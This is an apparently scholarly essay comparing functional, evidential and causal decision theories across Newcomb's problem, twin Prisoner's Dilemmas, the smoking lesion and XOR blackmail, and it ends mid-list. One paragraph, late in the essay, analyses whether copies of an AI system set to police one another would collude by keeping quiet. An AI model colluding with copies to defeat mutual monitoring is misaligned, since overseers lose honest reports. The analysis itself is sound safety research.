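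The predictor in Newcomb's problem forecasts what d returns. If the agent supposes that she alone has switched to f, the forecast about d stays the same and two-boxing looks $1,000 better. To make the forecast match her act, she must suppose that everyone who predicts d does so as if d behaved like f. She must then still ask what would happen if d returned something it does not return, so Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that FDT′ doesn't avoid the difficulty.

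This argument assumes that the predictor would still examine d. If the agent instead supposes that she was already running f when the predictor examined her, FDT′ avoids counterpossibles in Newcomb's problem and amounts to intervening on the earlier decision rule, D̃₀. This supposition doesn't help in the case of twins in separate rooms, because replacing the program in one room doesn't change the program in the other.

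### One output or a whole rule

An FDT node represents a function's output on one input, while D̃ gives the agent's response to every possible observation. Yudkowsky similarly distinguishes a computation, such as 678 × 987, which has a single fixed answer, from an algorithm, such as "multiply by three", whose output depends on its input. *Towards a New Decision Theory* also frames a decision in terms of one output. Its agent has source code S and a string X recording all its memories and perceptions, and must choose an output string Y.

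In Transparent Newcomb, D̃ has four deterministic values. An FDT graph has two logical nodes with two values each, FDT(P, G, full) and FDT(P, G, empty), and the contents of the box determine which node controls the act. With m possible observations and k acts, D̃ has kᵐ deterministic values, while FDT needs m nodes with k values each. Setting D̃ is equivalent to setting all m nodes at once. An FDT agent uses her observation to select which node to set, rather than conditioning on it as a causal agent does.

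If the agent observes nothing relevant, the two approaches coincide. They can differ when the value of one response depends on another. Suppose two copies of an agent sit in separate rooms, one with a red light and the other with a green light. Each must press a left or right button, and they win $1,000 if they press different ones. The copy under the red light sets only her response to red. If she thinks the response to green is equally likely to be left or right, she expects $500 from either button. The other copy is in the same position, so if both break ties by pressing left, they win nothing.

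An agent who chooses a whole rule can compare "left on red, right on green" with the alternatives and see that it wins $1,000 for certain. The opposite rule is just as good, but both copies break the tie the same way, so they adopt the same rule. Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version of FDT in which the agent chooses a whole rule. In that version, the node they set holds the same information as D̃ on its logical reading.

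The two kinds of graph still differ in what can point into these nodes. The mechanised graph of the smoking lesion problem has an arrow from the lesion to D̃, which do(D̃) cuts. Yudkowsky and Soares instead give the agent one of two utility functions, so that she values smoking at $1,000 if she has the lesion and at −$1 if she doesn't. Each utility function gives her a different decision function, and their graph has a node for each decision function's output. The lesion's arrow goes into the act, not into either output, and determines which output her body carries out.

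Suppose an agent has the lesion but doesn't know it, and assigns it probability p. When she supposes that her function returns "smoke", the probability of the lesion stays at p without cutting any arrow. Smoking has the higher expected value, by p × $1,000, because the function she is setting controls her body only if she has the lesion. The mouse and the cheese would also have to be modelled this way, without the arrow Ũ → D̃. In FDT, an agent with different payoffs computes a different function, so she sets a different node.

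Other players may respond to how an agent decides as well as to what she does. A commenter on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* described a Prisoner's Dilemma in which someone submits a program to play against programs that run timeless decision theory. Mutual cooperation pays 5 each and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector gets 6 and a lone cooperator 0. The other programs know what has been submitted, but each is equally likely to face it or another timeless program. If the submitted program follows CDT, they expect (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so they cooperate and the CDT program gets 6. A timeless program would have got 5. Yudkowsky replied that he had designed the theory for cases where others respond to the agent's decision, and that here they respond to how her decision depends on theirs. An arrow from the agent's output in a graph could not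 represent that response.

### Early objections to the graphs

Some early readers disliked the idea of a mathematical object with arrows into the physical world. One commenter on Salamon's post compared the "Platonic computation" to phlogiston, the substance that chemists once believed burning things released. Another argued that two physical processes can be compared directly, just as two similar plants don't have to be instances of an abstract plant. He added that nobody can always tell whether two programs give the same outputs. Yudkowsky and Soares say they posit a logical object only to simplify the exposition, and they take no position on whether such objects exist. Their reply addresses the worry about metaphysics but not the problem of recognising when two programs share an output, which affects where the arrows go.

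Another commenter asked what happens when the hardware fails, for example if a cosmic ray flips a bit and the agent's body does something her algorithm didn't return. The reply was that every node in a Pearl-style graph already has its own source of random error, which can include rare faults. The commenter wanted instead to let the hardware select which algorithm the agent runs. The later smoking lesion graph has this structure, with a lesion in place of the cosmic ray. That structure suits cases where the agent is unsure which function she computes, while an error term is enough for rare faults.

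Yudkowsky himself doubts that Bayesian networks are the right tool for representing mathematical uncertainty. In a causal chain A → B → C → D, someone who knows A is usually still unsure about D and can learn more by observing C. But if A logically implies B, B implies C, and C implies D, then someone who knows A and these implications already knows D. Imperfect predictors are a further problem, because the forecast and the act are no longer outputs of a single computation. Yudkowsky draws an arrow from the agent's computation to the forecast because changing her computation would change the forecast, but not vice versa. He calls this reasoning somewhat ad hoc.

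Readers of the 2009 outline also asked why a graph that mixes physical and logical arrows should never contain a cycle. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* makes the absence of cycles a condition of setting up the graph correctly. One suggested answer was that arrows can run from logical nodes to physical nodes but never the other way. This rules out mixed cycles, since a path that leaves the logical part of the graph can't return to it. The physical part has no cycles as long as causes precede their effects. The smoking lesion graph follows the rule, because the lesion selects between two outputs without changing either.

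Cycles can also arise among the logical nodes themselves. If two mathematical facts imply each other, a modeller can merge them into one node, as Yudkowsky recommends. Merging doesn't help with programs that depend on each other's outputs. Arbital describes a program, FairBot1, that runs its opponent's code and cooperates if the opponent would cooperate with it. When FairBot1 plays a copy of itself, each copy runs the other and neither finishes. Since both copies perform the same computation, the graph would have one node with an arrow into itself.

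A second version, FairBot2, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. When two copies play each other, Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that each proves the other will cooperate, so both cooperate. Their outputs have a definite solution even though each depends on the other, but Pearl's procedure of setting a node and recomputing everything downstream can't find it.

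## Physical and logical interventions on a decision rule

Two copies of a program can follow the same decision rule without either affecting the other, so it isn't obvious what a graph should imply about changing the rule in one copy. MacDermott and colleagues start from the principle that a causal model must specify how to measure each variable and how to set it. These specifications give every combination of interventions a definite probability distribution, which the graph's arrows must agree with.

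The description of a decision problem usually makes it obvious how to measure and set a variable. In Newcomb's problem, for example, one could measure the prediction by reading the predictor's notes and set it by changing her mind before she fills the box. But when a program has a twin, the description doesn't specify what it means to set the program's rule.

### Two ways to set one rule

In MacDermott and colleagues' version of the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, the same source code S compiles into a working program in each room. D̃ is the rule the agent's program follows, T̃ is the rule her twin's program follows, and T is the twin's act. One could measure D̃ by testing the program in the agent's room.

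One way to set D̃ is to tamper with the compiled program in that room. This leaves the twin's program unchanged, so no arrow runs between D̃ and T̃. They are correlated only because the source code S is a common cause of both (D̃ ← S → T̃). This is the physical notion of causality, which is also Pearl's.

One could also set D̃ by changing what the source code compiles to everywhere. This would also change the twin's program, so the arrow D̃ → T̃ replaces the common cause. MacDermott and colleagues regard setting D̃ this way as an intervention on an abstract logical variable and call the graph a logical-causal model.

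Using the dollar payoffs from Yudkowsky and Soares, let q be the probability that the twin cooperates. In the physical graph, do(D̃) cuts the arrow from S to D̃, so q is the same whichever rule the agent considers, and defecting is worth $1,000 more, just as two-boxing was under do(D). In the logical graph, setting D̃ also sets T̃, so the twins either both cooperate or both defect:

| Supposition | Cooperate | Defect |
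|---|---|---|
| do(D̃), physical graph | $1,000,000q | $1,000,000q + $1,000 |
| do(D̃), logical graph | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Condition on D or D̃, either graph | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

Choosing a rule instead of an act therefore doesn't make a causal agent cooperate. She observes nothing in this game, so her rules match her acts one to one, and neither D nor D̃ affects the twin in the physical graph. In Newcomb's problem, choosing a rule can help her because the predictor examined her, which provides the physical path D̃ → P̃ → P. There is no such path between the twins because neither has examined the other.

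A physical intervention further upstream would produce cooperation. Soares and Fallenstein point out that if a programmer can edit one agent after copying it, CDT correctly advises making that agent defect. But a programmer who is still writing the code that both agents will run should make it cooperate, because her choice sets S, which changes both programs by ordinary causation. The agent in the room comes too late to set S, just as an agent facing Newcomb's boxes comes too late to set the rule that the predictor examined. Under the logical reading, the agent in the room can reason as though it were still writing the code.

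The twins don't have to be identical. Soares and Fallenstein use payoffs of 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 3 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator. If the opponent's act matches the agent's with probability a, the expected payoff is 2a for cooperating and 3(1 − a) + a = 3 − 2a for defecting. An agent who lets the opponent's act vary with her own should therefore cooperate if a is above 0.75. At a = 0.9, for example, she expects 1.8 from cooperating and 1.2 from defecting.

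An evidential agent cooperates with her twin in either graph, but the physical graph can mislead her if she has read the source code, S. Observing S blocks the path D̃ ← S → T̃, so the graph implies that her act is no evidence about her twin's. Yet MacDermott and colleagues stipulate that she can find out what the code does only by deciding, so her act remains excellent evidence. Yudkowsky's example of two calculators raises the same difficulty, because an observer who has inspected every transistor still expects their displays to agree. She can use the physical graph only if S represents what the code does rather than its text, which makes S a logical variable too.

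### Which twin the arrow starts from

The arrow D̃ → T̃ makes one twin's policy a cause of the other's, although the twins are in the same position. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that one could instead imagine the two policies causing each other, but they choose to model the world from the first-person perspective of one agent. Her twin would draw the arrow the other way, and a graph with both arrows would contain a cycle.

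The one-way arrow gives the right answer for do(D̃), but the wrong one for do(T̃) if setting T̃ also means changing how the code compiles everywhere. That change should alter the agent's rule, but the graph has no path from T̃ to D̃. On this reading, the graph is not a causal Bayesian network, because such a network has to give the right distribution for interventions on any set of its variables.

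The graph is consistent if setting the two rules means different things. Setting D̃ could mean changing what the code does everywhere, while setting T̃ could mean tampering with the program in the twin's room. Taking the first-person perspective then means imagining logical interventions on one's own rule and physical interventions on everyone else's. This is harmless for an agent who only wants to compare her own options.

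A single graph for both agents requires a different solution. Merging D̃ and T̃ would restore the symmetry, but the merged node would have two object-level children, and a mechanism variable has only one. One could instead add a logical node for what the code does, with arrows into both D̃ and T̃, and evaluate either agent's options by setting that node. Both rules are then physical variables again, and neither agent intervenes on her own mechanism variable. Yudkowsky and Soares draw Newcomb's problem in a similar way, with arrows from a logical node into the act and the forecast.

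### Six decision theories

MacDermott and colleagues classify decision theories by how they suppose a choice and by whether they are updateful or updateless. A theory can condition on the choice, intervene on it in a causal model, or intervene on it in a logical-causal model. This gives six queries:

| | Evidential | Causal | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updateful | E[U \| D, Obs] | E[U \| do(D), Obs], causal model | E[U \| do(D), Obs], logical-causal model |
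| Updateless | E[U \| D̃] | E[U \| do(D̃)], causal model | E[U \| do(D̃)], logical-causal model |

The established names don't match this scheme. Without a qualifier, "EDT" and "CDT" mean the updateful versions, while "FDT" means the updateless one. MacDermott and colleagues also treat FDT as choosing a whole rule, although Yudkowsky and Soares's formula sets only the response to the current observation.

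They report these verdicts:

| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One-box | Two-box | Cooperate |
| CDT | Two-box | Two-box | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | One-box | Two-box | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One-box | One-box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One-box | One-box | Defect |
| FDT | One-box | One-box | Cooperate |

FDT differs from CDT in two ways, and updateless CDT and updateful FDT each adopt one of them. An updateless causal agent chooses a whole rule but assumes that she controls only her own copy of it, while an updateful functional agent assumes that her copies will act as she does but chooses only a single act. Among these interventionist theories, only FDT, which combines both changes, one-boxes in Transparent Newcomb and also cooperates with a twin.

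EDT agrees with updateful FDT on all three problems, and updateless EDT agrees with FDT. Conditional probability is much better understood than logical intervention, so if these pairs always agreed, there would be little reason to use either version of FDT.

### The smoking lesion

In the smoking lesion problem, if the lesion affects the agent's decision rule D̃, conditioning on D̃ and intervening on it give different answers, because the rule is evidence about cancer but has no effect on it. Updateless EDT therefore abstains, while updateless CDT and FDT smoke. Being updateless doesn't help the evidential agent, because she has no observation to ignore.

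Evidential theorists often reply with the "tickle" defence. As Huttegger describes it in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, sophisticated agents can break correlations between acts and states by introspecting on their beliefs and desires. The lesion works by making people love smoking, so an agent who has it should notice the urge. Once she knows whether she has the urge, smoking gives her no further evidence about the lesion, so she can smoke without receiving bad news. Critics have used mathematical models of deliberation to argue that the defence fails. Huttegger argues that it works for some deliberative processes, but presents this as a modest proposal.

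The tickle defence has a drawback in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the version of EDT that smokes also two-boxes, because an agent who already knows her predisposition learns nothing about the prediction from her act. It is also unclear how an updateless agent could use the defence, since the urge is an observation and she doesn't condition on observations.

A mechanised graph allows a version of the defence that avoids both difficulties. Suppose the lesion causes the urge, the agent observes the urge, and her rule specifies what to do with and without it. The lesion then affects an input to her rule but not the rule itself, D̃. Suppose also that half of people have the lesion, that they and only they feel the urge, and that smoking is worth $1,000 with the urge and −$1 without it. The rule "smoke only with the urge" is worth $500,500, and "never smoke" is worth $500,000.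 Conditioning on D̃ and intervening on it both give these figures, so the updateless evidential agent smokes if she feels the urge. She still one-boxes in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor responds to the rule itself.

This defence requires the lesion to work entirely through something the agent can observe. *Smoking Lesion Steelman* describes a case where it doesn't. Half of the robots in a population love smoking and gain 10 units of utility from it, while the other half lose 1 unit if they smoke. Any robot that is destroyed loses 100 units. A hunter has the serial numbers of all the smoke-lovers and destroys those robots whether or not they smoke. Each robot uses its own utility function to make decisions, but the part that holds its beliefs can't access that function. The robots also can't introspect, so they learn about their own tastes only from what they do.

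Smoking gains a smoke-lover 10 units, since it gets −90 if it smokes and −100 if it doesn't. But an evidential smoke-lover treats smoking as evidence that it is a smoke-lover and that the hunter will destroy it. If every robot has a small chance of smoking at random, a commenter's formula implies that smoke-lovers will smoke only 1.5 times as often as the others. At that rate, a robot that smokes is a smoke-lover with probability 0.6, so a smoke-lover values smoking at 10 − 60 = −50. It also values abstaining at −50, because about half the robots that abstain are smoke-lovers. If smoke-lovers smoked any more often, smoking would look worse than abstaining.

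*Smoking Lesion Steelman* concludes that CDT gets this case right and updateless EDT doesn't, because the robot has no helpful position of greater ignorance to reason from. Another commenter blamed how the robots calculate. A smoke-lover considers the possibility that it isn't a smoke-lover, but still values smoking at 10 in that case. If the robots used the right utility function for each possibility, both types would do the same calculation. Their acts would then give no evidence of their tastes, and smoking would be worth 4.5 units more than abstaining on average.

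The same commenter changed the payoffs so that CDT seems to do worse. Smoke-lovers now get 10 from smoking if the hunter destroys them and −90 if it doesn't, with no separate penalty for being destroyed. Other robots always get −100 from smoking. A causal smoke-lover that thinks it has a 50% chance of being a smoke-lover values smoking at 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 90 = −40, so it abstains. An evidential smoke-lover reasons that only a smoke-lover would choose to smoke, so it expects to be destroyed and to gain 10 from smoking. Someone else replied that abstaining is sensible for a robot that really can't tell which type it is.

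The robot example distinguishes updateless EDT from FDT, but it is a weak argument for either theory because the robots' decisions use a fact that their beliefs leave out. *Smoking Lesion Steelman* calls this a bad design, though not an unrealistic extrapolation of current AI systems, and acknowledges that the result may depend on this particular kind of ignorance.

### XOR blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein's "Evidential Blackmail" problem is harder for EDT to dismiss. An agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance that a company she has invested in is about to have a scandal, which would cost her $150 million. A researcher known for honesty learns whether there will be a scandal and perfectly predicts whether the agent would pay $100 million on receiving a certain letter. The researcher sends the letter if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or if there is a scandal and she would refuse.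 The letter explains this arrangement and asks for the money. Yudkowsky and Soares replace the scandal with termites and call the problem XOR blackmail, because the agent gets the letter only if there are termites or she would pay, but not both.

Suppose the letter arrives. If the agent pays, there is no scandal and she loses $100 million. If she refuses, there is a scandal and she loses $150 million. An evidential agent therefore pays, even though paying can't prevent a scandal. A causal agent refuses, because do(D) leaves the probability of a scandal the same whether or not she pays.

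The cost of EDT's answer is clearer if we calculate the average loss before the letter arrives. An agent who would pay receives the letter 99.6% of the time, so she loses 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million. An agent who would refuse loses 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million. An updateless evidential agent compares these two averages and refuses, as does an FDT agent.

In the graph, the scandal and the prediction both have arrows into the letter, so the letter is a collider. The agent's rule affects the prediction but is independent of the scandal until she conditions on the letter, which opens a path between the rule and the scandal. Updateless EDT does not condition on the letter, so the path stays closed.

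The tickle defence doesn't work in XOR blackmail. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an evidential agent pays even if she knows herself perfectly, and even if she knows that she is going to pay. In the smoking lesion problem, knowing about the urge removes the connection between smoking and the lesion, but the connection in XOR blackmail doesn't come from a hidden motive. As long as the agent gives both acts some probability, she can infer from each act what the researcher predicted, and then from the letter whether there is a scandal. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the only way to make her refuse is to push her probability of paying to zero, so that she can't evaluate paying.

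### Reversing the arrow for updateful FDT

MacDermott and colleagues say that EDT and updateful FDT "intuitively disagree" about XOR blackmail. Whether they disagree depends on how an updateful FDT agent uses her graph.

She sets D in a logical-causal model. With the usual arrow D̃ → D, this would give the same answers as CDT, because do(D) cuts the arrow and leaves her rule unchanged. MacDermott and colleagues therefore suggest reversing the arrow, arguing that choosing an act should logically affect one's rule. In Newcomb's problem, the path is then D → D̃ → P̃ → P, so on the supposition that she one-boxes, the box is full with probability 0.99. With a twin, the path is D → D̃ → T̃ → T, and she cooperates.

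The reversed graph no longer fits the definition of a mechanised network, because D̃ is now a child of D, which leaves D without a mechanism. This makes little difference when the agent observes nothing, but when she observes something, her act reveals only one entry in her rule. For example, one-boxing when the box is full is compatible with both "always one-box" and "one-box only if full". D̃ would need a table giving the probability of each rule, and an arrow from the observation to determine which entry the act settles.

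Reversing the arrow also creates a cycle whenever the agent observes something that depends on a prediction of her act. In Transparent Newcomb, the arrows run D → D̃ → P̃ → P → D. XOR blackmail has a similar cycle, because the agent's act would affect the prediction and therefore the letter she sees before acting. The intervention do(D) breaks the cycle by removing the arrow from the observation to D, so the query still has an answer, but the graph before the intervention isn't a Bayesian network. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this kind of cycle elsewhere by making predictions depend on rules instead of acts.

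Even so, the query gives the opposite answer to the one they expect. In Pearl's notation, E[U | do(D), Obs] means intervening first and then conditioning on the observation in the resulting distribution. If the agent sets D to "pay", the researcher predicts that she will pay, so the letter's arrival means there is no scandal. If she sets D to "refuse", its arrival means there is one. Paying therefore loses her $100 million and refusing loses her $150 million, so she pays, as EDT does. The order of intervening and conditioning makes no difference to a causal agent, because in her graph the act does not affect the letter.

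She could instead condition on the letter first and then intervene. Her act then can't change how likely a scandal is, so she refuses. But in Transparent Newcomb, the same procedure implies that the full box in front of her would probably have been empty if she had two-boxed, so she one-boxes unless she was almost certain beforehand that she would two-box. This contradicts the verdict that MacDermott and colleagues report for updateful FDT.

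To two-box in Transparent Newcomb and refuse in XOR blackmail, she has to condition on her observation and then hold it fixed while she sets D:

| How the agent uses her observation | Transparent Newcomb | XOR blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Set D, then condition on the observation | Two-box | Pay |
| Condition, then set D and let the observation change | Usually one-box | Refuse |
| Condition, then set D and hold the observation fixed | Two-box | Refuse |

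Conditioning before intervening makes this a counterfactual query, because the agent uses what actually happened to work out what would have happened otherwise. She therefore needs a structural causal model, which contains more information than a causal Bayesian network.

She can instead keep the arrow D̃ → D rather than reversing it, and change only the entry in D̃ for what she has observed, which is close to how Yudkowsky and Soares's formula works. D̃ then remains the mechanism of D, and the graph has no cycle. MacDermott and colleagues say that, as far as they know, nobody had proposed an updateful form of FDT before, though they see a similarity to work by the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory is also closely related, since it too conditions on the agent's situation before performing surgery on a logical node.

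### Garrabrant's three axes

MacDermott and colleagues say their scheme simplifies one that Scott Garrabrant outlined in an informal discussion in 2021. Garrabrant separates three choices: evidential or causal, updateful or updateless, and physical or algorithmic. An agent with a physical view thinks she is choosing for one body at one moment, while an agent with an algorithmic view thinks she is choosing for every agent like her in a situation like hers.

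These choices allow eight combinations, which MacDermott and colleagues reduce to six by arguing that the distinction between physical and algorithmic is unnecessary for evidential theories. What an agent decides here and now is evidence about what similar agents decide in similar situations, and vice versa. The distinction matters only for agents who intervene, because they must choose between two kinds of causal model.

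This argument works for twins but not for the smoking lesion. Suppose, as in Yudkowsky and Soares's version, that people with the lesion compute one decision function and people without it compute another. Learning "I smoke" is evidence that the agent has the lesion. Learning that the function for people with the lesion returns "smoke" is not, because this mathematical fact is true whether or not the agent has the lesion. An evidential agent who conditions on the mathematical fact therefore smokes, while one who conditions on her physical action abstains.

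MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge a related exception, the updateless decision theory that Wei Dai proposed in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. It is meant to be evidential, updateless and algorithmic, and it seems to disagree with updateless EDT about the smoking lesion. MacDermott and colleagues prefer to classify it as logical-causal, and add that it is hard to compare with FDT because neither has a formal definition. Reclassifying it keeps the number of theories at six but doesn't show that conditioning on an algorithm's output is the same as intervening on it. Yudkowsky and Soares mention an evidential version of FDT that conditions on its own output, but they set it aside because nobody has defined probabilities conditional on a false logical statement.

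### Updateless EDT as a substitute for FDT

MacDermott and colleagues suggest that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, both for making decisions and for analysing the incentives of machine-learning systems. It needs only the correlations between rules and outcomes, so nobody has to decide which logical arrows to draw. They add that it seems to disagree with FDT only on problems that philosophers consider questionably well defined. The comparison depends on what connects the agent's rule to the rest of the world:

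| Source of the correlation | Condition on D̃ | do(D̃), physical | do(D̃), logical |
|---|---|---|---|
| A predictor has examined the rule | One-box | One-box | One-box |
| A twin has the same source code | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate |
| A lesion affects the rule and causes cancer | Abstain | Smoke | Smoke |

In the physical graphs, the shared source code is a common cause of the agent's rule and her twin's behavior, and the lesion is a common cause of her rule and cancer. Updateless EDT preserves both correlations, and updateless CDT breaks both. FDT preserves only the correlation with the twin's behavior, because only the twin runs the agent's decision function. Updateless EDT can replace FDT as long as no common cause like the lesion is present.

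Conditioning on a rule is also safer than conditioning on an act. In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent chooses between $1 and $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray reverses her choice, and she then needs a $1,000 check-up. If she almost always takes $1, taking $100 is evidence that a ray has hit her, so under EDT she values it at −$900 and takes the $1. An updateless evidential agent conditions on the rule "take $100" instead. The ray changes her act without changing her rule, so it has the same tiny probability under either rule, and she values the rule "take $100" at almost $100.

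Yudkowsky and Soares's objection that an evidential agent can't evaluate an act she is certain not to take applies equally to rules, so she must still give a rule some probability of being hers. Rules are also harder to observe than acts. Someone who sees a player one-box when the box is full can't tell what the player would have done if it were empty, so estimating E[U | D̃] requires either many trials or access to the player's program.

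Machine-learning systems can make this access easier, and the substitution works well for some questions about their incentives. MacDermott and colleagues mention safety proposals in which several AI systems police one another, in the hope that mutual defection will keep them honest. Suppose two copies of a system can each gain by reporting the other, but both do better if both keep quiet. Copies that follow CDT report each other, while copies that follow either FDT or updateless EDT keep quiet, so FDT and updateless EDT give an analyst the same answer about whether the copies might collude.

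Trained systems also have an ordinary counterpart to the lesion. In Kenton and colleagues' example of a mouse on an icy floor, the usual location of the cheese is a common cause of the mouse's decision rule and the payoff.

Suppose 80% of mice live in rooms where the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and is worth 1 unit. The others live in rooms where it is on the right with probability 0.1 and is worth 2 units. A mouse still ends up where it intended with probability 0.75. Every trained mouse goes the better way for its room. An analyst wants to choose a rule for a new mouse without knowing its room:

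| Supposition | "Go right" | "Go left" |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on D̃ among trained mice | 0.70 | 1.40 |
| do(D̃) | 0.68 | 0.52 |

Mice that go left do better because they live in rooms with more valuable cheese. Conditioning on D̃ therefore recommends "go left", although a new mouse would do better on average by going right. One could object, as with the smoking lesion, that the new mouse doesn't belong to the population that produced the correlation. This is a good reason for the new mouse to ignore the trained mice, but then they can't provide the probabilities that updateless EDT needs.

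The analyst can remove the correlation by also conditioning on the kind of room, if she knows it. But every trained mouse in a given kind of room follows the same rule, so she has no data on how well the other rule would work there. She needs some mice that learned badly, or an experiment that assigns rules at random, which would measure the effect of do(D̃) directly.

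## How the arrows of a logical graph could be found

An agent who uses a logical-causal model needs to know which arrows it contains and how strong each dependence is. For the other decision theories, MacDermott and colleagues can describe how she might gather the probabilities she needs:

| Theory | Quantity to estimate | Way to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | E[U \| D, Obs] | Watch similar agents choose |
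| Updateless EDT | E[U \| D̃] | Watch agents whose rules are known |
| CDT | E[U \| do(D), Obs] | Assign acts to similar agents at random |
| Updateless CDT | E[U \| do(D̃)], physical | Assign decision rules at random |
| FDT | E[U \| do(D̃)], logical | No known method |

The first four methods are idealised, since they need a supply of agents who resemble the one deciding, but it is clear what a successful study would look like. MacDermott and colleagues admit that FDT has an "epistemic problem", because nobody can yet say, even in principle, how its agents could learn what they need to know. An experimenter can't change the value of a mathematical fact the way she can change a program's rule. MacDermott and colleagues think FDT needs something like a formal theory of logical causality.

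### Editing the shared source code

The closest thing to an experiment is to edit source code that several agents share. Vivek Hebbar's *Operationalizing FDT* (LessWrong, 13 March 2026) has an example that shows what this would measure. Someone runs three simulations of a deterministic agent in identical circumstances. Each copy can pay $1 to press a green button, and the agent gets $1,000 if at least two copies press.

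If an experimenter edits the code before anyone copies it, she finds that "press" earns $1,000 − $3 = $997 and "do nothing" earns $0. If she changes only one copy while the other two do nothing, pressing loses $1. A causal agent who is sure that the other copies will do nothing will therefore also do nothing. A commenter on the post observed that a little doubt would change the agent's decision. If the agent thinks the other two act independently and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of pressing, then exactly one of them presses about 0.2% of the time, and pressing gains the agent about $1 on average.

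Here the edit gives the answer that FDT is meant to give, as it does for twins with the same source code. It fails to do so when the systems share no source code, although *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020) describes the dependence in FDT as logical rather than causal. Suppose two companies independently write programs that compute the same function, and the programs meet in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Editing one company's code doesn't change the other program, so defecting comes out $1,000 better in the experiment, as it did in the physical graph, whereas an FDT agent is supposed to cooperate.

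Editing the program also fails when the predictor only reasons about the agent. Suppose she has never run the agent's code but has proved that any program meeting its published specification will one-box. Editing the program after that changes neither her proof nor the contents of the box. Editing the specification before she reads it would change her forecast, but only by ordinary physical causation. Neither edit shows what she would have forecast if the same specification had implied two-boxing.

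The experimenter could try to edit every system that computes or represents the function, but she would need a list of those systems, which the arrows were supposed to provide.

Some people will also doubt that the edit answers the right question. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* says that decision theories concern which decisions are wise, not how to program an AI. One reader called this definition tendentious. A causal theorist who accepts it can agree that a programmer should write "press" and still think that a single copy, which can no longer change the others, should do nothing.

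### Which function a physical system computes

William MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that there is no objective fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. The foreign calculator might work out the sum and then negate it, or "−" might mark positive numbers where it comes from, in which case the two machines run the same algorithm in different notation. MacAskill thinks the choice between these descriptions is arbitrary. If so, it is also arbitrary whether a predictor who simulates the agent has run the agent's algorithm, and FDT doesn't determine whether to one-box.

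The example is a smaller problem than it seems, because a logical graph needs only a node for the sum, an arrow from it to each display, and a table for each arrow. The two machines don't have to run the same algorithm. In one table the display shows the sum, and in the other it shows the sum with the sign reversed. Someone who sees 7336 on the ordinary calculator can predict −7336 on the foreign one under either description. Similarly, a predictor's simulation might print "two" whenever the agent would take one box. If the predictor knows this and fills the box accordingly, the forecast still depends on what the agent's function returns.

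MacAskill expects the difficulty to return for any account of this dependence, and he gives a stronger example. On most theories of physical computation, a system computes a function if its states map onto the steps of the computation. If the map can be chosen freely enough, very many systems compute very many functions at once. Some process in the US economy might happen to match the agent's algorithm. To suppose that her function returns something else, she would then also have to suppose that the economy is different.

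A natural reply is to allow only short maps that work for many inputs. For a calculator, one short map from displays to numbers works whichever keys someone presses. To read sums off the economy, someone would have to work out each answer and build it into the map. This restriction excludes cases like the economy, but it makes computing a function a matter of degree, since nobody has said how short the map must be or how many inputs it must cover. It also excludes the predictor who proved a theorem from a specification, even though an FDT agent is supposed to treat her forecast as dependent, because she doesn't go through the agent's steps or respond to a range of inputs as the agent would.

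Critics in forum discussions also object to the direction of the arrow. Evolution didn't choose a mathematical function and then build a human brain to implement it. People describe the function afterwards, by asking what the brain would do given various inputs, so the physical facts seem to determine the function and not the reverse. Yudkowsky's point that such arrows represent an observer's uncertainty answers this objection when the graph is used for prediction, but not when it is used for surgery.

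MacAskill has two further objections that depend on where the boundary of the function lies. He points out that most ways of predicting someone don't involve anything like running her algorithm. For instance, a predictor might know only that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. An FDT agent would presumably regard this as a mere correlation and take both boxes, although one-boxing was supposed to be the theory's great advantage. MacAskill reports Abram Demski's suggestion that FDT's defenders could accept two-boxing in these cases, but replies that the intuition in favour of one-boxing never depended on how the predictor worked.

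Demski's suggestion seems reasonable if the agent knows how the predictor works. A Scottish agent who knows that the forecast depends only on nationality already knows the forecast. She learns nothing more about the box from her choice, so even an evidential agent would take both boxes.

If she doesn't know the method, she can assign a probability λ to the forecast depending on what her function returns, and a probability q to the box being full if it doesn't. If we ignore the predictor's mistakes, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × (λ + (1 − λ)q), and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × (1 − λ)q + $1,000. One-boxing is better whenever λ is above 0.1%.

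The same calculation helps with MacAskill's objection about discontinuities. He imagines a process like the smoking lesion that determines both whether people one-box and whether the box is full. In this case FDT recommends two-boxing. If an agent instead inspects the process and fills the box accordingly, FDT presumably recommends one-boxing. Between these cases are agents who only partly understand what they are doing, so at some point a tiny physical change must reverse the recommendation. If dependence comes in degrees, λ can stand for its strength, and the recommendation reverses at λ = 0.1%. But the two options are equally good at that point, and every theory that maximises expected utility has such thresholds. This reply can't provide a way to measure λ, however. And if MacAskill is right that there is no fact about which algorithm a process runs, λ may not be the probability of anything.

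Even a full list of the systems that compute a function would leave open what else to change. *Contaminated Worlds Theory* gives five readings of the supposition that 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336:

- Arithmetic is otherwise the same, so subtracting equal amounts from both sides shows that 0 isn't equal to 0.
- Addition has an exception for this one pair of numbers. Then 6288 + 1047 + 1 may still be 7336, and the order of adding starts to matter.
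- The plus sign stands for another operation, such as subtraction.
- The numeral 1048 names a different number.
- The right-hand side of the equation is in base 16.

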